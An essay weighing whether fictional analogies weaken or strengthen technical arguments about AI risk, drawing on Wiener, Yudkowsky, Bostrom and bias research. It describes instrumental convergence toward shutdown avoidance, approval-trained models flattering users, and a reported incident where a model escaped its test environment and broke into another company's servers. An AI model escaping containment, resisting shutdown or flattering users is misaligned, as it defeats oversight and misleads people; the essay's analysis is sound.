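# Whether Fictional Analogies Weaken or Strengthen Technical Arguments About Future AI

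## How fiction entered arguments about AI, and what a fictional analogy does

People on every side of the public argument about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on fiction. A fictional analogy compares a real or expected thing with something in an invented story, to explain the thing or to support or dismiss a claim about it. The best-known case is the comparison with *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film in which Skynet, a military computer network, turns on humanity. Others involve *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Researchers who warn about AI disagree about how to handle these comparisons. Some want to keep fiction out of the reasoning altogether, some avoid it only in public, some accept a comparison when they think it is accurate, and a few write new stories.

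### The Terminator question in 2026

The comparison usually arrives as a question. A researcher describes a risk from AI, and the listener asks whether it is like *The Terminator*.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces that month's wave of coverage to the resignation and two statements that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking laboratories and countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development.

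The films came up almost at once. Three days after the resignation, the Swiss site Watson ran an interview by Crucitti (2026), *«Terminator-Szenario»*, in which an AI expert explained how real the danger was. A week later, the columnist Steven Greenhut reassured Californians in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). NPR followed with a programme on killer AI in the cinema, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues' *Cineplexity* (2026), with a headline that credited Hollywood with foreseeing it. In October, the AI specialist Reinhard Karger addressed the same question in Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026).

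Journalists were asking a similar question three years earlier. Euronews' *Generative AI* (2023) offered its audience a choice between the nuclear winter of *Terminator* and the robotic paradise of *Wall-E*. An AFP report from the same month, published in The Jakarta Post as *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023), described Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg as "a seductive image, particularly for the media".

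On 22 July 2026 people began to speak of "Skynet Day", after an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, reported the name and listed the films that the incident brought to mind. David Pogue opened CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) by calling loss of control to computers one of science fiction's oldest plots, then said that over the summer it had stopped being fiction.

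### Butler, Turing and Wiener

Early technical arguments about AI already referred to fiction, so it was not something journalists added later. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should "expect the machines to take control", as they might in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872 about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of what they might become. Turing mentioned the novel after giving his reasons, as a pointer for listeners who had read it. Those reasons are brief and open to dispute, but they do not depend on the novel.

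Butler came up again nine years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener complained that the public dismissed Butler's prediction of machine rule because people assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He did not defend the novel as accurate. The machines Butler knew "involved only power", he wrote, whereas those of 1960 had begun to do some thinking and communicating. Wiener saw this difference between the novel and reality as a reason to worry more, although people usually cite such differences as a reason to worry less.

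Wiener had evidence from outside fiction. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs that learned could beat the people who had programmed them. Machines also acted faster than their operators could follow, so an operator might realize too late that one should be switched off. Wiener then brought in the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. He paired the fable with the example of a bottle factory that runs a program for maximum productivity. Its unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

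Wiener retold the apprentice's story at greater length in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), together with the fisherman and the jinni from the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", which he had already used in 1960. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wiener, Norbert*, he also published two science fiction stories as W. Norbert, one of them "The Miracle of the Broom Closet" (1952), and the novelist Frank Herbert later borrowed his terminology for *Destination: Void* (1966). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, in a review of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI, describe it as once "confined to expert circles and science fiction novels", and at the start some of the experts also wrote science fiction.

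### The argument behind the comparison

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The basic argument for taking it seriously is that machines may become more capable than people and may not share people's aims. If both happen, people may no longer be able to decide what the future looks like.

The extreme case of the first step is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The second step concerns misalignment, an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users did not intend. Wiener argued for a version of both steps in 1960. He held that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful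 imitation of it".

A further claim, instrumental convergence, explains why a misaligned machine might be dangerous even if its goal is dull. It holds that AIs with very different goals would share intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. A highly capable system that ran Wiener's bottle factory and could make its own long-term plans would make fewer bottles if someone switched it off, and more if it acquired more sand and electricity. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to prove theorems or cure a disease. The 2023 AFP report, in the version carried by This is Beirut, described the worry in ordinary words, saying that most disaster scenarios begin with machines that outstrip human capacities, escape control and "refuse to be switched off".

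The Jakarta Post quotes the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn telling AFP that "Robots are not evil". She was responding to the film more than to the argument, which does not depend on hatred. She also doubted that AI would give machines higher reasoning abilities, which is a real objection to the argument's first step.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, told National Geographic that machine intelligence develops unevenly and may never cross a single threshold like those shown in films. In the same article, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang says he does not find the extinction argument "plausible in the slightest". Franzen worries less about the aims of machines than about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. The argument's two steps also establish only a possibility. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that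 insiders trade estimates called p(doom), but that no scientific method yields the odds. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement added to the argument.

### How an analogy works: "The Monkey's Paw"

An analogy has a source, which the audience already knows, and a target, the thing under discussion. The speaker claims that a relation between parts of the source also holds between parts of the target. The source and target will always differ in many other ways, but most of these differences are harmless, because a difference breaks the analogy only if the relation depended on it.

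In Jacobs's story a sergeant-major back from India shows a family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. His host wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the son works comes to report that the son has died in an accident there, and that the company, admitting no responsibility, offers the family £200. The parents wish him back, hear knocking in the dark, and spend the last wish on sending the ghost away. The parts line up like this:

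| In the story | In the machine |
|---|---|
| The paw | A system that pursues whatever objective it has |
| The wish for £200 | The objective that designers wrote down, or the score they trained the system to raise |
| The unspoken condition that the son should live | Whatever the designers care about and left out |
| £200 as compensation for a death | A high score at a price nobody wanted to pay |

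Wiener writes that magic, if it grants you anything, "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". In his military example, a machine programmed to win a war game under some conventional definition of victory will pursue victory even if that means exterminating your own side, unless the definition includes your side's survival.

The most obvious difference between the monkey's paw and a computer is that the paw carries a curse. A holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate, and nobody builds that into a computer. Wiener's analogy still works without the curse, because it requires only that requests be granted literally. But literalness alone doesn't explain the harm. Money can reach a household in many harmless ways, and Jacobs chose a terrible one because he was writing horror. Anyone who applies the analogy to machines therefore has to explain why a machine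 would choose a harmful route. The usual explanation is that a system has no reason to protect what its objective omits, so a thorough search for the highest score will sacrifice the omitted thing whenever doing so raises the score. Researchers can test this claim about optimisation, and the story adds nothing to it.

Another difference is that nobody can interrupt a wish. Wiener wrote that people normally get what they want by comparing intermediate results with what they expected and turning back before it is too late. The danger is greatest when the process is indirect and nobody can see how well it has worked until the end. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. The analogy therefore works well for machines that people can't inspect as they run and poorly for machines that people can watch and stop. Finding out which kind a given AI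 system is requires examining that system.

How well the comparison with a literal-minded wish-granter fits present-day chatbots depends on what counts as the wish. If it is what a user types, the comparison looks weak, because chatbots have a fair grasp of what people mean by ordinary requests. If it is the score used in training, the comparison looks much stronger. Bengio, whom R Street Institute columnist Greenhut quotes, says current systems "are trained on human approval", with the result that a model confirms and amplifies false beliefs people bring to it. On that account, developers asked for approval, and flattery is one way of supplying it. Greenhut had encountered such flattery himself. An AI agent praised his patience in a dispute, then turned inexplicably harsh once he told it to stop flattering him.

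### Label, illustration, evidence, scenario

Few people who mention a film work the comparison out like that. Often the story is only a label, and the speaker never says which relation is supposed to carry over. A label can be harmless when the speaker means something definite by it. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", and Kellman and Bahr report that he meant weapons that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. In other cases the label changes the claim. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and Greenhut's column turned this into the chance that "robots will destroy the human race". A reader who dismisses that because killer robots seem silly has rejected something Hubinger did not assert. A label also doesn't have to refer to a particular film.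 In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the extinction claim "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", and calling it a "story" partly dismisses it before any argument begins.

Turing and Wiener mostly used fiction to illustrate arguments they already had. A simple way to check for this use is to delete the story and see what is missing. Without "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", Wiener's 1960 article still has the checkers programs, the difference in speed between humans and machines, and the bottle factory.

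Treating the events of a story as evidence about the world is much more doubtful, yet people do it both to dismiss the danger from AI and to stress it. *Will AI destroy humanity?*, a column The Daily News ran in 2026, calls AI apocalypse implausible partly because, having seen how *The Terminator* ends, "we are unlikely to be foolish enough" to repeat the mistake. Kellman and Bahr write that Skynet now "looks more like a forecast". The column assumes that a disaster would have to happen as it does in the film, through control of nuclear weapons, and that audiences heed films. The second assumption might be true, but it needs evidence about audiences. A film's resemblance to a later event shows foresight only if the film-maker had grounds for expecting that event, and Kellman and Bahr themselves repeat the legend that the idea came to Cameron in a fever dream.

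In 1964 Wiener described legends, myths and literature as a store of the "accumulated common sense of humanity", which makes them sound more like evidence than illustration. Tales of careless wishes could well preserve real experience of bad bargains and over-literal servants, but we can learn little about how a learning machine carries out instructions from experience of how people give them.

A scenario is a concrete, dated account of how the future might go, written to inform decisions and not only to entertain. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in story form, is a prominent example. The argument for writing scenarios is that there is no record of the future to consult. Wiener made the same point about nuclear war. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so planners knew its consequences "only by conjecture" and relied on war games. He distrusted the games too, because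 their rules lagged behind the facts and the people who guessed the least damage could pass for the most patriotic.

### What "weaken" and "strengthen" can mean

Fiction can strengthen or weaken an argument about AI on three separate measures. The first is soundness, meaning whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. The second is whether the audience understands the claim and comes to care about it. The third is the speaker's credibility, especially perceived expertise, which is how competent the audience believes the speaker to be.

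People arguing about *The Terminator* often confuse these effects. Someone who objects that films distort people's reasoning and someone who replies that films get people to listen could both be right about the same film. If a researcher uses "The Monkey's Paw" to explain a badly chosen objective to a parliamentary committee, the story doesn't change whether the argument about optimisation is sound. The members may grasp in a minute what a technical account would have taken an hour to get across, but one of them may also report afterwards that the AI expert told a ghost story.

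## The case against: stories mislead reasoning about the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. When he raised the subject, people usually asked about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He would answer that he tried to avoid generalizing from fictional evidence, his term for drawing conclusions about the world from invented events. His *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) is the best-known statement of the case that fiction makes arguments about AI less sound. Yudkowsky argues that people can reason badly from a story without believing any of it, though he accepts the point, often made in the films' defense, that nobody claims they are true.

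### Yudkowsky's argument

A forecaster who doesn't know which of three things will happen can give each a probability, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability. The characters may be ignorant, but the author has to choose, so a story about the future contains definite answers even to questions on which its author had no opinion.

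The name "*The Matrix*" covers several guesses: that machines will become intelligent, fight a war against people, win it, keep the survivors in capsules and feed them a simulated world. Anyone who asks whether AI will turn out like *The Matrix* is asking about all of these at once, though it sounds like a single question.

Yudkowsky next measures, in bits, how much evidence it takes to single out one possibility. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose a film settles twenty such questions, including whether the AI belongs to an army, whether it attacks within a day of becoming intelligent, and whether any people survive. The film is then one of 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible stories. Eighteen bits of evidence would cut these to four, and it would then be sensible to ask whether the film's story is the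 right one, because two more bits would settle it. Somebody who opens the conversation with that question is asking it without those eighteen bits. In Yudkowsky's figures, *The Matrix* is a 100-bit proposition that people bring up without the 98 bits needed to make it worth considering.

The million is a simplification, since real details don't each have a 50% chance, and one detail often makes others more likely. In general, the probability of a whole story is the probability of its first detail, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Even if each of twenty details had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have only about a 12% chance. Gary Marcus has used this kind of multiplication against *AI 2027*. But the calculation counts only against someone who asserts every detail. A speaker who mentions *The Terminator* to mean that a military AI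 might resist shutdown has asserted only two or three of the twenty, so the improbability of the others doesn't weaken the claim. I suspect much of the disagreement over the film arises because speakers don't say which details they mean.

Starting from a film also determines what people discuss. *The Matrix* brings to mind marching robots and the question of who will win. In Yudkowsky's view, the conversation then leaves out the variety of minds that people might build, how much the outcome depends on how they build the first ones, and the difficulty of predicting anything smarter than yourself. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, a question that limits the options without claiming that either is right. He compares it to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Euronews offered its audience the same sort of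 choice in 2023, between *Terminator* and *Wall-E*.

Finally, people can consult a film as they would a historical case, even when they know it is fiction. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet when Yudkowsky said "suppose we build a very smart AI", people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He writes that the film is "not believed, but it is available". The Daily News columnist who expected humanity to avoid Skynet's mistake, having seen how the film ends, reasoned this way.

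Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence about future technology. Someone had cited Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers would add little intelligence, because its most advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

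The points about probability and detail hold regardless of human psychology. The points about framing and memory depend on it, and Yudkowsky supports them mostly with anecdotes. He also cites experiments in which briefly seeing a single word shifted people's estimates, and infers that a two-hour film must have a much larger effect. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the more dramatic results of this kind, and even without those failures, his inference from a word to a film was a guess.

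### What storytellers need

Five years before Yudkowsky's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, he wrote, we should expect to overrate the futures that make good stories. His example of a neglected future is sudden human extinction, without warning and without a successor. It may be much more probable than heroes repelling an army of robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so hardly anyone has seen it on screen. Bostrom advises shifting some credence from the dramatic hypotheses to the boring ones, and thinks this might raise the total probability we assign to existential risks.

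Bostrom advises discounting the plausibility that a scenario gains from being familiar. This advice is easily misread as a reason to dismiss AI catastrophe because it sounds like a film, but a listener who already finds the film's version silly has no added plausibility to discount. Bostrom also presents the bias as a supposition, calling the evidence on how people estimate risks ambiguous and citing one study that found the data consistent with roughly rational estimates.

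John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction, had listed more specific distortions in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). Robin Hanson, an economist, republished the list in 2006 under the heading "Biases of Science Fiction", and Yudkowsky's essay in its later form cites Hanson for it. Cramer's reasons are practical ones:

- A technology with too much power spoils the suspense.
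- Readers lose their way unless the future looks much like the present, so authors change only a few things.
- Characterization requires a small cast, though real technological revolutions involve thousands of important people.
- Characters can't be much more intelligent than the author.

Two of these biases suggest that fiction would make a superintelligence look weaker than it would be. An author can't write down a plan that only a much smarter mind could devise, and a story in which the machine won immediately would have no plot. So a reader who corrects for the biases Cramer describes might end up more worried about AI than the films would make them, though less worried about robot soldiers.

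Cramer called science fiction's record unimpressive. By 1990 the genre had depicted many nuclear wars that didn't happen, and as far as he knew no story had accurately predicted AIDS, the opening of the iron curtain or Dan Quayle. The science fiction scholar Gary Westfahl (2009) attributes the successes, such as Jules Verne's submarine, to the law of averages, because writers have made thousands of predictions and some were bound to come true. Anyone who cites a correct prediction as proof of foresight should therefore also report how many predictions failed.

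Westfahl also names seven fallacies behind the failed predictions. One is the fallacy of drama, the assumption that change comes through a single event or hero. Americans strongly disapproved of unmarried couples living together in the 1950s and generally accepted it by the 1970s, and no one person brought that about. He then proposes to predict the future by finding forecasts that rest on these fallacies and expecting them to fail. One of his own examples has since shown that this goes too far. Hugo Gernsback imagined huge solar power plants in the 1920s, and Westfahl, writing in 2009, thought ground-based plants of that kind made little sense compared with small units on homes and businesses. Large solar plants are now common. Gernsback may have reasoned badly by analogy with older power stations, but bad reasoning doesn't make a prediction false, and neither does getting a forecast about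 AI from a film.

### Movie-plot threats

Vivid detail can also lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2005) complained that American officials were defending against particular plots, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. This works only if officials guess the right plot. If the government spends billions defending subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. Schneier wanted to fund intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the attackers plan.

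Several of Schneier's "movie plots" had really happened. Richard Reid hid a bomb in his shoe, and bombers attacked the London Underground. Officials were misled because they could so easily picture a repeat, and a true story can have that effect just as an invented one can.

Schneier's argument also depends on an opponent who can change targets. Guarding the subway pushes attackers toward the bus, but watching for an asteroid doesn't change its path. In *The Ultimate Movie Plot Threat* (2007), Schneier reported NASA's estimate that finding at least 90% of some 20,000 potentially hazardous asteroids and comets by 2020 would cost about $1 billion. The existence of films about asteroids was no reason to ignore the danger. A misaligned AI that looked for ways around obstacles would be closer to Schneier's terrorists, so guarding only the nuclear launch systems because Skynet used them would repeat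 the officials' mistake.

### Availability and the conjunction fallacy

The psychological case rests largely on the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) used a series of experiments with 877 people to study the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but other influences on memory can distort the judgment. ideas42's *The Availability Heuristic* describes a test that asked people whether the letter "r" appears more often at the start of a word or in third position. Words are easier to recall by their first letter, which favours the wrong answer, the start of a word.

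In a later, cleaner test, described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the second number can't be smaller. Yet the median estimates were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for "n". Students given a minute to list such words averaged 6.4 ending in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" in sixth place.

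A film might affect a viewer's memory as "-ing" does, by making one kind of AI disaster easy to recall while the wider class remains hard to search. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments judged the events of a film. Experiments on viewers would be needed to show whether films change what they expect. Availability can also produce complacency. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because they have no past case to remember.

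The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a statement more probable when a detail is added to it. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, 31, single and outspoken, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer. When they asked another group which statement they would bet on if a correct bet won $10, 56% still picked the detailed one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version of the problem.

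The most important test of stories about the future took place in Istanbul in July 1982, at an international congress on forecasting. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

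| What the forecasters read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| A 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% |
| A dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.36% |

The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although it can only have lowered the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it natural to ask how likely the effect is once the cause has happened. Suppose an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a break in relations 40% of the time. The chance of both is then 0.4%, but a forecaster has been thinking about the 40%, which pulls the answer upward.

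No forecaster saw both versions, so we can't tell from the experiment which group was nearer the truth. Reading about the invasion may have made a remote event seem too likely, or the people who read only about a break in relations may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. The oil results fit the second explanation to some extent. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller there because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. A scenario can therefore remind forecasters of a cause they had overlooked and still lead them to overestimate the scenario's own probability. Someone who hears a detailed story about an AI takeover should estimate how likely a takeover is by any route, and check that the story's probability is lower.

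Reassuring stories can lead to the same error. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias people towards outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A story in which every safeguard on an AI works as designed depends on such a chain.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed how deep these errors go, arguing that many of them disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, as in "how many out of 100". Tversky and Kahneman had found in 1983 that this wording reduces the conjunction fallacy. Jason Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's programme but much less so to his attempt to discredit the original findings. The dispute changes little for stories about AI, because films don't provide frequencies and there are no past encounters with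 superintelligence from which to calculate them.

### Analogies that involve no story

The objection extends to comparisons with real things. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Either animal may be charming when young but could still maul its owner as an adult, however well the owner treated it. People also raise golden retrievers, which are also another species but rarely maul anyone. The chimpanzee example shows that a good upbringing doesn't guarantee a safe adult, but it gives no reason to think an AI will resemble a chimpanzee more than a dog. A speaker who chose the chimpanzee because it is menacing has assumed the conclusion.

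Westfahl found the same kind of choice in stories about space. Writers compared space with America, so they expected settlers to cross over, build new lives and win independence. He thinks Antarctica is the better match, a frozen waste where small groups of scientists live and nobody is eager to emigrate. This comparison is also a choice, but Westfahl supports it with reasons a reader can check, such as the lack of air, water and food on the Moon.

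To support a probability with an analogy, someone would have to collect the relevant cases before looking at how they turned out, and then count the outcomes. That is hard to do for AI because people disagree about which cases are relevant. Defenders of analogies reply that their critics also rely on comparisons that may fail. Someone who rejects the chimpanzee analogy and expects AI to stay helpful because present chatbots are helpful is comparing future systems with current ones. This reply is fair, but researchers can at least examine current systems and find out which of their properties change as they become more capable.

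### Fictional insight and thought experiments

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, answered Yudkowsky by distinguishing fictional evidence from fictional insight. *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) summarizes the idea as saying that fiction can expose you to a hypothesis or way of thinking you hadn't considered. Dai pointed out that a reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need this, because it would already have considered every hypothesis and worked out its consequences. People haven't, so they can learn from a novel even if it contains no facts.

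Yudkowsky is right that a film can't supply the eighteen bits of evidence. His argument is weakest on where possibilities come from, since people won't look for evidence about a possibility they have never thought of. Fiction can suggest possibilities, but storytellers choose them for drama. An idea from fiction is useful when the reader then does the analysis that the author didn't.

Cramer drew on Theodore Sturgeon's story "Microcosmic God" (1941), in which a biochemist breeds a race of tiny, super-intelligent creatures that invent things for him and finally shut him out behind a shield he can't break. The story suggested to Cramer that evolving very small machines might be more dangerous than designing them, because evolution is harder to control. He then turned to engineering, where researchers had suggested counters to limit how many copies a device could make. He concluded that designers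 could readily prevent runaway replication. He may have been too confident, but anyone who disagrees can argue about whether the counters would work.

Philosophers have a more ambitious defence, based on thought experiments, which are short fictions that scientists and philosophers use all the time. In the most famous one, Galileo imagines tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo could therefore see without an experiment that the assumption contradicts itself. Catherine Elgin has argued that longer fictions can work similarly, by setting up conditions and letting readers see what they lead to. John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument in picturesque form, and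 is no better or worse than that argument.

Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) comes close to a thought experiment about machines. A robot must obey orders and, with lower priority, protect itself. Its makers have strengthened the self-protection rule because the robot was expensive, and a man casually orders it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The two rules balance at a certain distance from the pool, so the robot runs in circles around it. A reader can check that this follows from the rules as Asimov states them. The story is therefore a counterexample to the claim that sensible rules in a sensible order must produce sensible behaviour, whether or not anyone ever builds a robot.

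An author can make anything happen in a story, so readers need to check whether each event follows from the stated conditions. An event that does follow supports the claim that such conditions would lead to such an event, but one that happens because the author wanted it supports nothing. Readers have accused Yudkowsky of using plot events as evidence in his own parables. Even a coherent plot doesn't establish that its events are physically possible, as the time machine in *The Terminator* shows. To establish that, each step must also agree with what we know about the world.

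These replies don't refute Yudkowsky's central claim. Film-makers don't draw their plots from a sample of actual futures, so a hundred films about rebellious machines are no better evidence of how often machines will rebel than one film is. He gives a novelist's story at most the weight due to the novelist's own opinion. Vinge was a mathematician who had thought hard about machine intelligence, so his choices might be weak evidence if readers knew which he had made as forecasts and which for the plot.

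Many claims about AI, however, aren't about how often something happens. For example, someone may say that a machine would resist shutdown only if its makers had given it a wish to live. Wiener's invented bottle factory, run by a program that can plan ahead, is enough to show that this is mistaken. But the example can't show how likely anyone is to build such a program, or whether its operators could stop it.

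## The case for keeping a distance: film references cost speakers credibility

Referring to a film can make a speaker less credible even if it doesn't weaken the argument. Many people who warn about AI try to keep *The Terminator* out of their interviews because they expect listeners who connect the danger with a film to take them less seriously, however good their reasoning. Experiments on audiences could test whether they are right.

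### Piper, Harris and Yudkowsky

In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed existential risk from AI on the policy podcast *The Weeds*. The host, Matt Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was "for real". Piper replied that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*. She said work on the subject had been "sort of damaged" by science fiction in which robots come to loathe humanity and attack everyone with guns, because people who picture this will naturally find the idea ridiculous. The pseudonymous blogger skluug transcribed the exchange, and Yglesias later recalled in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that Piper's reaction to the analogy was "very negative".

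Piper's answer includes a claim that films have harmed work on AI risk and a policy for speakers, which is to reject the comparison. The policy doesn't follow from the claim. Yglesias had just played a clip, so his listeners were already thinking about the film, and Piper couldn't undo that by saying that the risk was different. She could accept the comparison, reject it or change the subject, and the harm that films have already done doesn't show which of these works best.

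She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. This example has the advantage of being real, but it illustrates a different danger, because the company sold a harmful product that could not itself resist being withdrawn from sale. A speaker who replaces the film with a more respectable comparison may end up warning people about a different risk from the one they meant.

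Three years earlier, the writer Sam Harris had interviewed Yudkowsky on his own podcast. In the transcript, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI* (2018), Harris wants to "close the door" on what he calls a cartoon fear, that armies of malicious robots will attack us. He says critics substitute this straw man for the real concern, misalignment. Yudkowsky answers that people on all sides are annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. He says nobody sensible thinks that computer chips will break the laws of physics and spontaneously start wanting to hurt people.

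According to *AI risk summary published in “The Conversation”*, an introduction for the general public, the risks "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator", because that character is strong, armoured and implacable but lacks extreme intelligence, the one feature worth worrying about.

Harris and the introduction both object that the comparison is inaccurate, which would matter even if it didn't hurt a speaker's credibility. skluug suspects that the real motive is usually reputation, and that advocates say AI risk isn't like the film because people think the film is silly and advocates don't want AI risk to seem silly too. skluug calls this habit dishonest. But even an accurate comparison could make a speaker look foolish.

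Speakers who avoid film references can still have their arguments distorted. Yudkowsky usually gives the example of an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips, which stand for any worthless outcome that nobody intended. He complains to Harris that people retold this as a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the world. In that version, the danger is giving a machine a stupid order. Yudkowsky was worried that developers don't know how to make a machine keep any particular goal, including a sensible one.

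### How the loss of credibility would work

A listener might misunderstand the claim. Yglesias admits that most people remember the *Terminator* films for Schwarzenegger's fights. If he says the films are about catastrophic AI risk, and his listener thinks he is worried about a strong android in a leather jacket, the listener will "understandably think I'm an idiot". He can correct the misunderstanding in a sentence by explaining that he means Skynet, whose nuclear war happens mostly off screen.

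It's harder to correct a listener who thinks your worry about AI came from a film. When skluug's essay appeared on a discussion forum, one commenter warned that people might draw this conclusion. A listener can understand exactly which part of the film you mean and still believe it.

Such a guess matters most when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. She believes that a well-informed researcher would warn her 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The researcher's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise her estimate to 25%. Someone whose worry came from a film would be equally likely to warn her in either case, say 60% of the time, so his warning should leave her estimate at 10%. If the speaker mentions *The Terminator* and she now thinks he is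 equally likely to be either kind of person, his warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%.

These figures are invented, but they show that it can be reasonable to discount a speaker who seems to have got an idea from a film. Rejecting the argument itself because of its origin, however, is the genetic fallacy. If the speaker explains why a machine with almost any goal would do better by avoiding shutdown, the listener can check the reasoning herself, wherever the idea came from. But nobody can check every argument, and busy people use what they know about a speaker to decide which arguments to spend time on. The strategic worry is that a film reference will lead them to skip the speaker's argument.

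On this account, a listener who hears the reference concludes that the worry came from a film, thinks less of the speaker's expertise, and then believes the message less or stops considering it. There is evidence for the link between expertise and belief. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* (2026) reports three preregistered studies, conducted in German, on whether information about an author changes how credible readers find a text about science. The author's academic expertise made a difference, but personal expertise and gender didn't. A researcher who came to seem like an amateur would therefore probably be believed less. Studies still need to test whether mentioning a film makes a researcher seem like an amateur.

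### Engineers and officials

The same commenter argued that the loss of credibility depends on the audience. Many machine learning engineers and technology policy staff are already sceptical about AI risk, and their jobs select for practical people who must decide quickly whether an idea deserves a serious hearing. If it looks silly, potential allies won't listen to the argument. The commenter accepted that the comparison might attract some other listeners, but thought "no, not like Terminator" was the better answer for these important audiences. A speaker can give that answer truthfully by emphasising the differences between the film and the real concern.

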